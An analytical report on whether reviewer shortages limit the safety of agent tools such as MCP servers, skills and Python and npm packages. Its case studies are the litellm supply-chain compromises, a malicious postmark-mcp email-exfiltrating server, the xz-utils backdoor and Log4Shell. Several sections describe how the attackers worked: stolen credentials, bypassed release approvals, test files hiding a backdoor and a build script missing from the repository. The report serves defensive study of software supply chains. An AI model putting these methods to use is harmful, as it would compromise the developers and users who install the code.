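# Review capacity in agent tool ecosystems: the evidence from open-source software

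## Packages, agent tools and who checks them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running commands or sending email. Much of what an agent can do depends on tools that outside developers write and publish. These tools are built on open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, reuse and build on. Public services have distributed such code for more than twenty years. A developer can publish code there in minutes, but judging whether a stranger's code is safe takes skill and time. The same is true of agent tools, so the record of open-source software bears on how far agents' safety depends on having enough people to check their tools.

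On 24 March 2026 an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor started an old tool in the engineer's configuration that FutureSearch had written itself. The tool needed litellm, free software that lets programs use many companies' language models, and a launcher called uvx downloaded the newest version. Attackers had uploaded that version six minutes earlier, according to FutureSearch's (2026) timeline. It contained code that collected cloud keys, passwords and other secrets from the machine and sent them to a server outside the litellm project. The engineer noticed only because a programming mistake by the attackers made the code keep starting copies of itself until the laptop froze. Nobody had deceived the language model, and FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*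 describes the root cause as mundane.

### What the engineer installed

litellm is a *package*, a unit of reusable software that others install from a *registry*. PyPI is the main registry for the Python language and npm the one for JavaScript. A *maintainer* is a person with the authority to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. When one piece of software needs a package, that package is its *dependency*, and a dependency's own dependencies are *transitive*. litellm reached the engineer as a transitive dependency: he had chosen the tool, and the tool brought litellm with it.

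How much this matters depends on how developers specify their dependencies. They can *pin* a dependency by naming one exact version, or they can accept any version above some minimum, in which case the installer normally takes the newest. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that list litellm as a dependency, 88% of which had requirements that allowed the malicious versions. A developer can also keep a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in a project, along with a checksum for detecting changes to it. But a lock file protects only the project that keeps it, and people who install that project as a package get whatever its looser published requirements allow.

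The tool in the engineer's editor was an *MCP server*, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Some MCP servers run locally, on the user's computer, and are installed as ordinary packages. Others run remotely, on the operator's machines, and the user gives the agent only a web address. The operator can replace the program behind that address at any time. The user installs nothing when this happens, so a lock file does not record the change.

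After the attack, FutureSearch moved to a remote server so that a poisoned dependency could no longer reach its users' files. This is an improvement, but it means users now rely on FutureSearch to check what it runs. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, uses the term *silent drift* for changes to a server whose name stays the same, and calls the ecosystem's instability structural. Local servers can drift too, because a launcher like uvx may fetch new code whenever the editor starts, as it did in March.

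*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes another reason that checking is harder. Calls to an ordinary dependency appear in the program's source, where a reviewer or a scanner can find them before anything runs. An application that uses MCP servers does not fix its calls to them in its code. It also has no standard configuration file that a scanner could look for, and nobody keeps a vulnerability database for MCP servers.

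An *agent skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. An agent calls an MCP server to get a result, but it loads a skill and follows the instructions, so a reviewer has to judge prose as well as code. Installing a skill means copying the folder to where the agent looks for it. The copy doesn't change until someone replaces it, although its scripts may still download other things.

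A skill works with whatever access the agent already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found evidence in half of them that the skill could run commands on the user's machine. Only about one in twenty looked malicious. The paper measures the two separately because even a well-meant skill can give its author's instructions extensive access.

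Users and agents find all these tools in a *directory*, a catalogue of MCP servers, connectors, plugins or skills. Catalogues differ in what they check before listing a tool. Anthropic lists an MCP server in its own directory only after a review, but a user can also add any server to Claude by typing in its address, and both kinds run on the same infrastructure. The official MCP Registry is closer to a directory than to a package registry, because it holds descriptions that point to a package on npm or PyPI, or to a remote address. The Model Context Protocol project's documentation says the MCP Registry verifies that publishers control the account or domain in a server's name, but leaves code scanning to the package registries and to the catalogues that draw on its data. An entry in it is therefore not evidence that anyone has read the server's code.

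### Three points of review

Three decisions can stop code before it runs on a user's machine. A maintainer accepts a change into the project, a registry or directory accepts a release, and a user accepts a dependency or an update. Each decision is a point of *review*, a chance to examine the code and judge whether it is safe and correct, but nothing guarantees that anyone does so.

The maintainer is best placed to understand a change, since it comes with an explanation and a history, but sees only what passes through the project. The malicious litellm release of March 2026 bypassed the project. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the maintainers' account, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) trace the attack to a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system. The compromised scanner gave the attackers LiteLLM's publishing credentials. No malicious code entered the project's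 main branch, so even a careful review of every proposed change would have missed the attack. FutureSearch had already reported, in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), that PyPI carried a version with no matching release in the project's public repository.

LiteLLM suffered a second attack on 21 October, and this time the malicious release went through the project's own build and approval process. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describe how the attacker first proposed a change to the release system but couldn't get it approved, because the project restricted who could approve changes there. The attacker then used an owner's stolen account to turn off that restriction. Publishing normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that requirement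 the same week to get releases and bug fixes out faster. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker started it with one stolen account and approved it with another, so the logs would have shown an approval even though no one had reviewed the release.

A registry receives finished releases in great numbers, without the reasoning behind them. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It depends heavily on outside researchers and users to report malware that is already public. Its strongest immediate response is *quarantine*, which temporarily blocks users from installing a suspect project.

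Finally, the user sees a name and perhaps a version number. Software often even chooses what to install for them, as uvx did for the engineer. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned people that they might have received the malicious package through an agent framework or an MCP server without asking for it. Those who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image pins the versions of its dependencies.

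### Vulnerabilities and malicious releases

A reviewer may be looking for vulnerabilities or malicious releases. A *vulnerability* is an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging package. A *malicious release* is a published version or tool containing code or instructions meant to do harm, such as the 2024 versions of the compression software xz-utils in which a trusted maintainer had hidden a backdoor.

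litellm had both within two months. In September 2026 Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reported several vulnerabilities that researchers at the security company Wiz had found by going through the code with an AI coding agent. One was a mistake in a login check, which let in requests it should have refused. The programmers who wrote it wanted the check to work. Finding such a flaw means working out what an outsider could make honest code do, which requires a grasp of what the software is for and where its inputs come from. Agent tools have plenty of these flaws: *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) catalogues 53 across 45 open-source MCP servers.

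A reviewer looking for malicious code must check more suspiciously for anything the software shouldn't do, because its author may have worked hard to hide it. One way to hide malicious code is to add it only after users trust the package. In 2025 somebody published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which posed as the MCP server of the email company Postmark. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the publisher built trust over 15 versions, and then version 1.0.16 began sending hidden copies of users' emails to an outside server. A directory that had examined an early version and listed the tool would have had no grounds to refuse it. OSV's public record of the case, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), has a "MAL" number, which distinguishes malicious packages from packages with flaws.

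The two dangers also differ in timing. A vulnerability can sit in code for years before anyone finds it, and once maintainers publish a fix, users should install it quickly. A malicious release does harm from the first minute, and users are safest waiting a while before installing new versions. PyPI recommends a *cooldown*, a setting that blocks a release until it has been public for a set time, such as three days. PyPI exempts security fixes from this advice, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown for them by default.

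The two pieces of advice conflicted for litellm's users in October. On the 15th, Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, passed on a warning to install the latest patch immediately, but six days later the newest version was malware. Waiting to upgrade also carries a risk, which may be growing. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can now turn a published fix into a working attack before users have upgraded. It plans to give some users fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before releasing them publicly.

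### When reviewers are the binding constraint

*Review capacity* is the amount of code, or the number of submissions, that the available reviewers can judge in a given time. It is plainly short in many places, but the shortage may not be what limits safety. Harm also depends on how soon anyone notices a problem (detection), how soon the responsible people fix it and cancel stolen credentials (repair), and how users install and update. Reviewers are the *binding constraint* only if adding review capacity would reduce harm more than spending similar effort or money on relaxing any of these other limits.

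The March attack has good enough figures to try this out. As a rough measure of harm, take downloads of the malicious versions:

downloads ≈ installs per minute × share of installs that take the newest version × minutes until quarantine

PyPI reported that litellm was installed about 1,700 times a minute and that 2 hours 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. The first report came after 79 minutes, and the quarantine followed 72 minutes later. PyPI counted more than 119,000 malicious downloads, which implies that about 46% of installs took the newest version. FutureSearch had earlier given a window of 46 minutes and counted about 47,000 downloads, while LiteLLM had given a window of about 40 minutes. PyPI's figures are later and come from the registry itself.

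Assuming a steady rate of downloads, PyPI staff ready to judge the first report the moment it arrived would have prevented about 56,000 downloads, a little under half. An instant first report, with PyPI responding no faster than it did, would have prevented about 62,000. If half of the installs that took the newest version had pinned an older one or waited three days, that would have prevented about 60,000. These are estimates of downloads, many of them by automated systems, not of people robbed. Because the estimates are close, the choice depends on how much money and effort each measure takes. A waiting period, or cooldown, takes a line or two in a configuration file, though a great many people have to add it. Round-the-clock expert staff are expensive, and hiring more of them could not have prevented more than about 56,000 downloads unless they examined releases before publication, which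 would be a much larger job.

The October attack is a clearer case. It began with a master key that LiteLLM had published by accident in May. Staff noticed, removed the file and identified the key as one to revoke, but they did not revoke it, and the attacker used it in October. The malicious version was on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz put its downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). More people reading LiteLLM's code would not have helped, because staff had already found the problem and failed to finish fixing it.

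More code review could have caught the September vulnerabilities before the Wiz researchers did. Once patches existed, the rest was up to users. Shriki reports that 9.6% of 3,074 litellm installations open to the internet accepted a default master key or required no login. Reviewers can get a bad default changed in the next version, but they cannot reconfigure other people's machines.

The limits also depend on one another, so the test is harder to apply than it looks from the arithmetic. PyPI received thirteen user reports in March, and FutureSearch could send one of them because the malware had run on its engineer's laptop. If everyone waits three days before installing, there are no early victims to report malware, so the wait protects people only if somebody examines the release in the meantime.

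## How review falls behind new code

The number of reviewers needed to examine every new release depends on how fast new code arrives and how long each review takes.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose that *a* submissions arrive each day, and that each of *c* reviewers can judge *m* of them a day. The whole team can then judge *cm* a day. When more arrive than that, the backlog grows by the difference:

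backlog growth per day = a − cm

This example assumes that a review takes ten minutes, which is short for judging unfamiliar code, and that a reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews, so *m* is 36. At PyPI's spring 2026 rate of up to 800 new projects a day, a registry would need about 22 full-time reviewers (800 ÷ 36 = 22.2). With exactly 22, the backlog would still grow by eight projects a day, so PyPI would need a 23rd. Because projects also arrive at weekends, the number rises to about 31 if reviewers work five days in seven. If a review takes an hour instead of ten minutes, the registry would need six times as many reviewers. These estimates exclude new versions of existing projects.

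Waits become long well before a reviewer runs out of time, because submissions arrive unevenly. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot save that time for the five submissions that come in at eleven. The busier the reviewer is on average, the longer it takes to clear each such burst, and the more likely it is that another arrives first. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a formula for the simplest case: one reviewer, submissions arriving at random, and exponentially distributed review times, meaning many short reviews and a few long ones. If *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up, which is *a* ÷ *cm*, then

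average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

If each review takes ten minutes, the average wait is ten minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time and 90 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. At 99%, the average wait is 16.5 working hours, or nearly three of the reviewer's six-hour days.

Waits are much shorter when a team shares one queue. The 23 reviewers in the PyPI example would be busy 97% of the time, but under the same assumptions a project would wait only about ten minutes on average, because one of the 23 is nearly always about to finish. The steep rise in waiting therefore mostly affects small projects, and most projects are small. In *Small World with High Risks*, a study of npm, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) found that a package has 1.35 maintainers on average over its lifetime.

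For a large team, growth is the bigger problem. Larson (2026) reported more than 900 new PyPI projects a day in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, slides posted in June. At 900 a day, the team of 23 would fall behind by 72 projects a day. After 100 days, 7,200 projects would be waiting, and a new one would wait almost nine days for review.

PyPI publishes projects immediately instead of holding them in a line for review, so the backlog is code that people can already install but no reviewer has read. PyPI's staff do work through a queue of malware reports. Larson counted more than 2,800 of these since the previous year's PyCon US conference, or about eight a day. That is a small load compared with 900 projects, so the average volume of reports is unlikely to be why PyPI took 72 minutes to act on the first litellm report in March. Response time probably depends more on having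 somebody available at any hour than on how many reports a team can judge in a day.

### How fast new code arrives

Agent skills seem to arrive even faster than Python packages. Pandey and colleagues cite two crawls of one skill marketplace, which found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later, a difference of about 1,940 a day. Reviewing that many skills at ten minutes each would occupy about 54 reviewers.

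But the crawls may have counted newly indexed skills as well as newly written ones. Many skill marketplaces are search engines for other people's GitHub repositories, where projects keep their source code. When a marketplace adds a large repository, hundreds of old skills can appear in a day. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 21,800 skills that marketplaces still listed although the repositories no longer contained them. They downloaded about 296,000 skills from three marketplaces and directly from GitHub. About a fifth were exact copies of others, which left 238,180 unique skills in March 2026. The unique count is closer to the reviewers' workload because a reviewer only has to judge identical copies once. But the count still includes skills that differ from others by a single character.

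Figures for MCP servers vary even more with the method of counting. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in June 2026 found 148,919 repositories matching terms such as "mcp server". Removing empty, inactive and toy projects left 33,319. Of those, 93.7% used the protocol for purposes such as email access or trading, rather than studying, extending or securing it. A search like this can measure interest in MCP but not the number of servers a directory would have to review.

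The official MCP Registry gives a better count. The tracker in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), last updated on 15 November 2026, puts the total at 64,935 servers. It uses the Registry's public interface, from which anyone can download every entry and count the distinct names. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent snapshot of 49,562 servers on 24 October. The tracker's monthly figures imply about 14,800 additions between the two dates, which would bring the snapshot's count to about 64,400, close to the tracker's total.

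According to the same tracker, publishers added 173 servers in November 2025 and 16,264 in October 2026. In the first half of November 2026 they added 11,161, or about 740 a day, close to PyPI's rate in the spring. A year earlier the rate was under six a day. The tracker leaves out servers that have since disappeared from the Registry, so it somewhat undercounts the earlier months, but this can explain at most a small part of the growth.

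Some tools listed in the Registry do not work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, picked 400 locally run npm servers at random and tried to start each one. The study found that 37.5% never started and only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with a client. A directory could run this test automatically so that its reviewers don't spend time on servers that fail. Those servers could still be harmful, though, because an npm package can run scripts during installation even if the server never works.

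Many of the newer entries are also harder to review. Nearly two thirds of the servers in Wang and colleagues' snapshot listed a remote address that the researchers could test. In a random sample of 1,000 of these, 292 gave no indication of their protocol version and rejected at least one request because it lacked a login. A reviewer can ask the operator for an account, but this takes time, and an account lets the reviewer test what the server does but not read its code.

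The counts for npm are older. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) reports more than 3 million packages and 25 million releases in September 2024. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025), citing npm's public data feed, reports over 3.5 million packages by July 2025. The difference suggests a net gain of roughly 1,600 packages a day, although both totals are rounded. The same paper classes about 18% of npm packages as trivial, meaning they contain very little code, so some reviews would be quick. It also found that trivial packages have vulnerabilities about as often as others.

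The table turns these rates into reviewers, at ten minutes a review and six hours a day, seven days a week.

| New items | Period | Per day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm packages | September 2024 to July 2025 | roughly 1,600 | about 45 |
| PyPI projects | Mid-2026 | more than 900 | at least 25 |
| MCP Registry servers | 1–15 November 2026 | about 740 | about 21 |
| Skills on one marketplace | December 2025 to January 2026 | about 1,940 | about 54 |

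A large software company could employ all of these people in one department. But these numbers allow for only one short look at each new item, and most of the code that users install reaches them later, as an update or a dependency.

### Updates and dependencies

npm's 25 million releases work out at about eight for each package, and Zimmermann and colleagues found almost the same ratio in 2018. A registry that wanted to review every release would therefore face several times the work in the table.

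In the MCP Registry, updates already outnumber new servers. *Same Name, Different Server* counted 72,606 version records in August, and *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports 257,748 by 15 November. The registry therefore gained an average of 1,700 to 2,500 versions a day, depending on the date of the August census. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take roughly 50 to 70 people.

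Reviewers could skip many updates if they knew which ones mattered, but the Registry's records help only a little. *Same Name, Different Server* compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address at least once. In 370 cases the address had moved to a different host while the server kept its name, and a reviewer would want to check those. But the Registry does not store the definitions of a server's tools, so a publisher can change what a tool does without the change appearing in the Registry.

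Dependencies multiply the review work for whoever installs the software. Zimmermann and colleagues traced the direct and indirect dependencies of all 676,539 packages that were on npm in April 2018. The average package listed only 2.8 direct dependencies, but installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, any of whom could publish a new version of one of those packages.

Newer studies have looked at different kinds of software, so they do not show whether the average has risen. A study by He and colleagues sampled 10,000 fairly popular GitHub projects that use npm, with data up to September 2023. The median project had 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies, or 23 direct and 848 transitive ones when tools that only its developers need are included. At ten minutes a package, one reviewer would need four and a half days to look once at every dependency in the finished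 software, and about 24 days to include the developers' tools.

The number of packages a project depends on varies greatly by programming language. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, resolved the dependencies of 50 popular projects in each of ten languages' registries. The mean was 83.7 packages per project for npm (JavaScript) and 10.2 for PyPI (Python). The npm figure includes developers' tools, which exaggerates the contrast, and the samples are small with a very wide spread. Still, an agent tool written in JavaScript probably brings in several times as many packages as one written in Python.

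Users largely depend on the same packages, so they could share review work that looks hopeless for a single user. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that if npm vetted the 300 packages that others depend on most, the number of unvetted packages behind an average install would halve. Vetting the top 1,500 would cut it to a tenth. Reviewers would also have to keep up with new releases. One new release of each of the top 400 packages came to more than 100,000 changed lines, or about 250 lines per release. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would have to skim, at 25 lines a minute. At an hour each, the 400 releases would take one reviewer 67 working days, or the team of 23 about three days.

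A small team could do a lot of good by concentrating on widely shared packages. Vetting these would protect against attacks like the ones on litellm, but not against malicious new packages, which PyPI says make up most of the malware it receives. These new packages often have names that resemble a popular one, and hardly anything depends on them.

### How much code gets a second look

Project histories on GitHub show roughly how often anyone besides the author looks at a change before its release. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, studied the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries: npm, PyPI, Crates.io (for the language Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). They took up to ten of each package's latest updates.

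They wrote a tool called Depdive, which compares the files in a released update with those in the project's repository, then traces each changed line to the *commit*, or recorded change, that introduced it. Depdive counts a commit as reviewed if GitHub's records show that somebody other than the author approved, merged or committed it, or if a separate review system left a mark. The tool could analyse 24,944 updates, about three quarters of those selected. It failed on most of the others because the project had not labelled the commit used to build the release.

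In 20.1% of the updates, the released package contained at least one file that Depdive could not find in the source repository. The share was about 34% for npm and PyPI and only 2% for Crates.io. Most of these files are probably there for innocent reasons. Many npm packages, for example, are written in TypeScript and published as JavaScript generated from it. But people who review changes in the repository never see the generated files, and an attacker can add malicious code when they are generated. The litellm release of March 2026 also had no counterpart in the project's repository.

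Imtiaz and Williams excluded the untraceable files and measured review of the remaining code. In the median update, somebody other than the author had reviewed 27.2% of the changed code. Full review occurred in 11.0% of updates, and 36.5% had no review. Across all the updates they analysed, 9.0% of packages had full review every time, while 29.7% never had any. These were among the most downloaded packages, and less popular ones are unlikely to be better reviewed.

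The true rates may be somewhat higher, because some projects discuss changes outside GitHub and Depdive also counted edits to documentation and configuration files, which several maintainers thought did not need review. The researchers sent their results to maintainers and received 96 answers. Of these, 83% agreed with the analysis fully or in part, and 12.5% said that they always required review. The generated JavaScript might explain some of npm's low median of 5.9%, but the median was almost the same (6.1%) for npm updates without any untraceable content.

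The rates may also be too high, because Depdive looks for a second account, and a second account doesn't prove that a second person read the code. Imtiaz and Williams acknowledge that an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account can propose a change from a fake second account and then approve it as the maintainer.

The most useful finding for security may be that updates tended to have either very high or very low review coverage. Imtiaz and Williams attribute the low coverage to how small projects work, where maintainers review outsiders' contributions but nobody reviews the maintainers' own. An attacker who steals a maintainer's account, or becomes a maintainer, can therefore avoid the only review such a project has.

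*Trusting code in the wild* (2024), a later study limited to Rust, covered the 1,000 most downloaded packages and everything they depend on. A second developer had reviewed 57,592 of 109,512 commits, or 53%. Imtiaz and Williams had found a median of 42.9% for Crates.io, but they counted lines within updates, so the two figures do not show that review has improved. There is some evidence that review has worsened in AI software, where much of the new code is machine-written. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers made fewer comments per line.

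### What a completed review catches

Reviewers can finish a review and still miss problems, which the arithmetic above doesn't account for. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. None found all the confirmed flaws. More experienced developers did not reliably do better, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

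The experiment probably overstates how well ordinary review works. Its participants knew they were being paid to find security flaws, whereas a registry's reviewer looks at one harmless submission after another and has little reason to expect anything else. The experiment also covered only vulnerabilities, so its results may be a poor guide to how often reviewers would find code that an attacker has hidden.

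Suppose a reviewer notices a given flaw with probability *p*. A team that reviews every submission then catches a share *p* of such flaws, however short its queue is. A second, independent reviewer raises the share to 1 − (1 − *p*)². If *p* is one half, the share caught rises from 50% to 75%, but the staff doubles, from 22 to 44 in the PyPI example. The real gain would be smaller because reviewers are not independent, and a flaw that is hard for one to see is usually hard for the next.

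False alarms also use up review capacity. In Pandey and colleagues' study of skills, a lead reviewer checked every claim that the automated scan had missed a threat and rejected two plausible ones. In one case, a reviewer had mistaken a randomly generated identifier for an attempt to fingerprint the user's device. If reviewers wrongly flagged 5% of PyPI's 800 daily projects and each flag took an hour to settle, PyPI would need about seven more people to handle the false alarms alone.

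A long queue makes these errors more likely, since the easiest way to shorten it is to spend less time on each item. Halving the review time to five minutes doubles *m* and would let 12 people keep up with PyPI instead of 23. But if *p* falls by more than half as a result, the team catches fewer flaws per hour than before, and the size of the backlog doesn't show this decline.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to detect this kind of decline inside AI companies. Independent auditors would pick a project and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI system. If they could not, work on the project would stop. A registry or directory could examine its reviewers in a similar way, or add submissions with known flaws to the queue and count how many the reviewers approve. Either method would leave reviewers less time for new submissions.

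## What xz-utils and Log4Shell show about thin maintenance

Many widely used packages depend on one or two people who maintain them in their spare time. Two failures drew wide attention to this arrangement. In the xz-utils attack, a stranger became a maintainer of a compression library and put a backdoor in it. Log4Shell was an honest mistake in the logging library Log4j, and it went unnoticed for eight years. Both projects were short of people, but in different roles, and only Log4j would have gained much from more thorough code review.

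### How xz-utils changed hands

xz-utils is a set of programs for compressing files, built around a library called liblzma. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others' help between 2005 and 2008 and went on to maintain the software unpaid. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed from emails and project records how an attacker joined him. As Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, tells it, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a small patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. More patches followed, and they look harmless even in hindsight.

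Collin was slow to deal with patches. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that one of Jia Tan's patches was still pending, and in May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised and wrote that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

*A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects* (Mensching, 2024) quotes the exchange that followed. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues had limited his ability to care, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens answered that "the community desires more" and suggested that Collin hand one of the two versions to someone else. Collin wrote that he had been thinking about that for a long time, but that a successor would need the skills,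 the time and a lasting interest in this particular software. In the same message, on 29 June, he called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

Mensching reads the thread as typical of how users treat maintainers, since everyone made demands and only the attacker offered help. The thread is weak evidence for that description, though many maintainers would recognise it, because the people complaining were probably not users. Their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks the attacker invented these people to pressure Collin. It's also unclear how much the pressure achieved. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest emails arrived. He was exhausted and had one capable volunteer, so he might have promoted Jia Tan anyway.

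By the end of 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could add changes to the project directly. Jia Tan published a first release in March 2023 and two days later changed the settings of Google's automated bug-finding service so that its reports about xz went to Jia Tan. In January 2024 the project's web page moved to GitHub, where Jia Tan could edit it. Collin wrote in *xz backdoor* (2024) that he alone kept access to the project's original site and server, but the official releases now came from GitHub.

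### A backdoor in two parts

Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024. Most of it was in two compressed files in the public repository that looked like test data. A compression library needs such files, including deliberately damaged ones, and according to notes that had been in the project for years, many of them were made by hand and had no source code. A reviewer who opened either of the two files would have seen meaningless bytes, as expected of test data.

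The other part was a script that unpacked the hidden code and inserted it into liblzma during the build. Jia Tan put this script only in the release archives that Linux distributions download, not in the repository. Honest projects often have extra files in their releases, so this one didn't stand out.

The attacker's target was OpenSSH, the program that lets administrators log in to a server remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with systemd, which starts a Linux system's services, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. Code in a file-compression library could therefore run in the login process. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on an affected server without logging in.

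Jia Tan then had to keep the backdoor hidden. On 4 March testers of Red Hat's distributions began to see memory errors in liblzma. Jia Tan published a fix that did nothing useful, and a day later replaced the two test files with a corrected backdoor, saying that the new files would be easier for others to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed. Several accounts with no other history pressed Debian to adopt it, which it did on 27 March.

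Andres Freund, a database developer who said he was not a security researcher, was running a pre-release version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He first suspected Debian's package, then found the fault was in xz itself. He published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release.

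The backdoor had reached very few systems by then, according to Red Hat, and Freund wrote that distributions had mostly put it only in pre-release versions. The three-day cooldown that PyPI recommends would have expired a month too early. Most users were protected because Linux distributions take much longer than three days to move software from testing to a stable release, and because people like Freund use the test versions for real work in the meantime.

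### Whether more reviewers would have stopped the xz attack

In 2022 xz-utils went from one maintainer to two, but the second, Jia Tan, was the attacker. The project's records show plenty of review from then on. In March 2024, for example, Collin submitted a patch, *MAINTAINERS: Add XZ Embedded maintainers*, that proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as the people responsible for xz code in the Linux kernel. A line in the patch states that Jia Tan had reviewed it.

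An earlier change shows how little such a record can mean. In June 2023, someone using the name Hans Jansen sent patches that sped up liblzma and also created the opening the backdoor later used. Collin reworked the last patch and Jia Tan merged it. Depdive, the tool Imtiaz and Williams built to measure review, would have counted that patch as reviewed because someone other than its author merged it.

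Collin may also have reviewed a malicious change himself and missed the problem. On 28 February 2024, Jia Tan altered the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. A subtle typo made the check fail every time, so the build always left the protection out. Collin is recorded as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the error, though Jia Tan could have forged the record.

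A third, honest maintainer who joined xz-utils in 2023 would have seen two unreadable test files in the repository, with a plausible explanation and no script to unpack them. To find the backdoor by reading, they would have had to compare the release archive with the repository and account for every difference, which few people did for any project.

Distributions could have avoided the trigger without extra reviewers by building xz from the public repository. Arch Linux began doing this on 28 March, the day Freund privately reported the backdoor. Collin points out that the test files are harmless without the script, which was missing from the repository. A future attacker could put the script in the repository too, but other people might see it there.

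A change to systemd also nearly ended the attack by accident. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. According to Cox, the change would apparently have defeated the backdoor, and the attacker may have hurried because of it.

So the claim that reviewers were the constraint is mostly wrong for xz in 2024. It is more accurate for 2022, when one trustworthy person with the right skills would have left no vacancy for Jia Tan to fill. But the project was short of maintainers whom Collin had reason to trust, and a project cannot fix that quickly by accepting whoever volunteers. In a reply posted the next day on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024), one person predicted that overloaded maintainers would now find it even harder to accept substantial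 help.

A commenter on the Linux news site LWN (2024) knew and trusted the little-known maintainer of another compression library, zlib-ng, but asked how anyone without that personal knowledge could tell such a person from Jia Tan. Past work doesn't settle the question, because two years of useful patches could come from an honest newcomer or an attacker. Meeting people or checking their identity might help, but it would exclude contributors with good reasons to stay anonymous, and a government could supply an operative with a real name.

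The Java version of xz remains thinly staffed. Open Hub's *xz java* shows 16 changes from one contributor in the year to February 2026, down from 95 changes from two contributors the year before.

### The feature that became Log4Shell

Log4j is a Java package that records events in a program, such as failed logins. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. The most detailed public account of the Log4Shell flaw is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board was a panel of officials and company experts that the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents.

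In July 2013 a user asked the Log4j team for a new feature and supplied the code. Log4j could already replace special expressions in its log records with values it looked up elsewhere. The new code let it look up values through JNDI, a standard part of Java that can fetch data and program components from other computers. The team reviewed the patch and accepted it on 18 July, a day after the user posted it.

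The danger came from a combination of features, each of which was useful by itself:

1. Programs log text that outsiders send them, such as the name somebody types into a login form.
2. Log4j searched that text for expressions and acted on any it found.
3. A JNDI expression could tell it to contact any server, including an attacker's.
4. The reply could contain code, which the victim's machine then ran.

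An attacker therefore only had to get one short line of text into a log, for example by typing it into the chat in the game Minecraft.

The Log4j team had followed its existing process for vetting new code. The Board concluded that a focused review by somebody who understood the security implications of JNDI could have found the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers did not have the resources for one. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security tests would have missed the flaw, though an extensive audit might have caught it. Log4Shell therefore supports the case for more review much better than xz does, provided that the extra reviewers know what to look for.

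The knowledge needed to spot the problem became public later, in August 2016, when two researchers showed at the Black Hat security conference how attackers could run code through JNDI lookups. Other researchers published related work in 2017 and 2019. Yet nobody reported the problem in Log4j until an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba did so on 24 November 2021.

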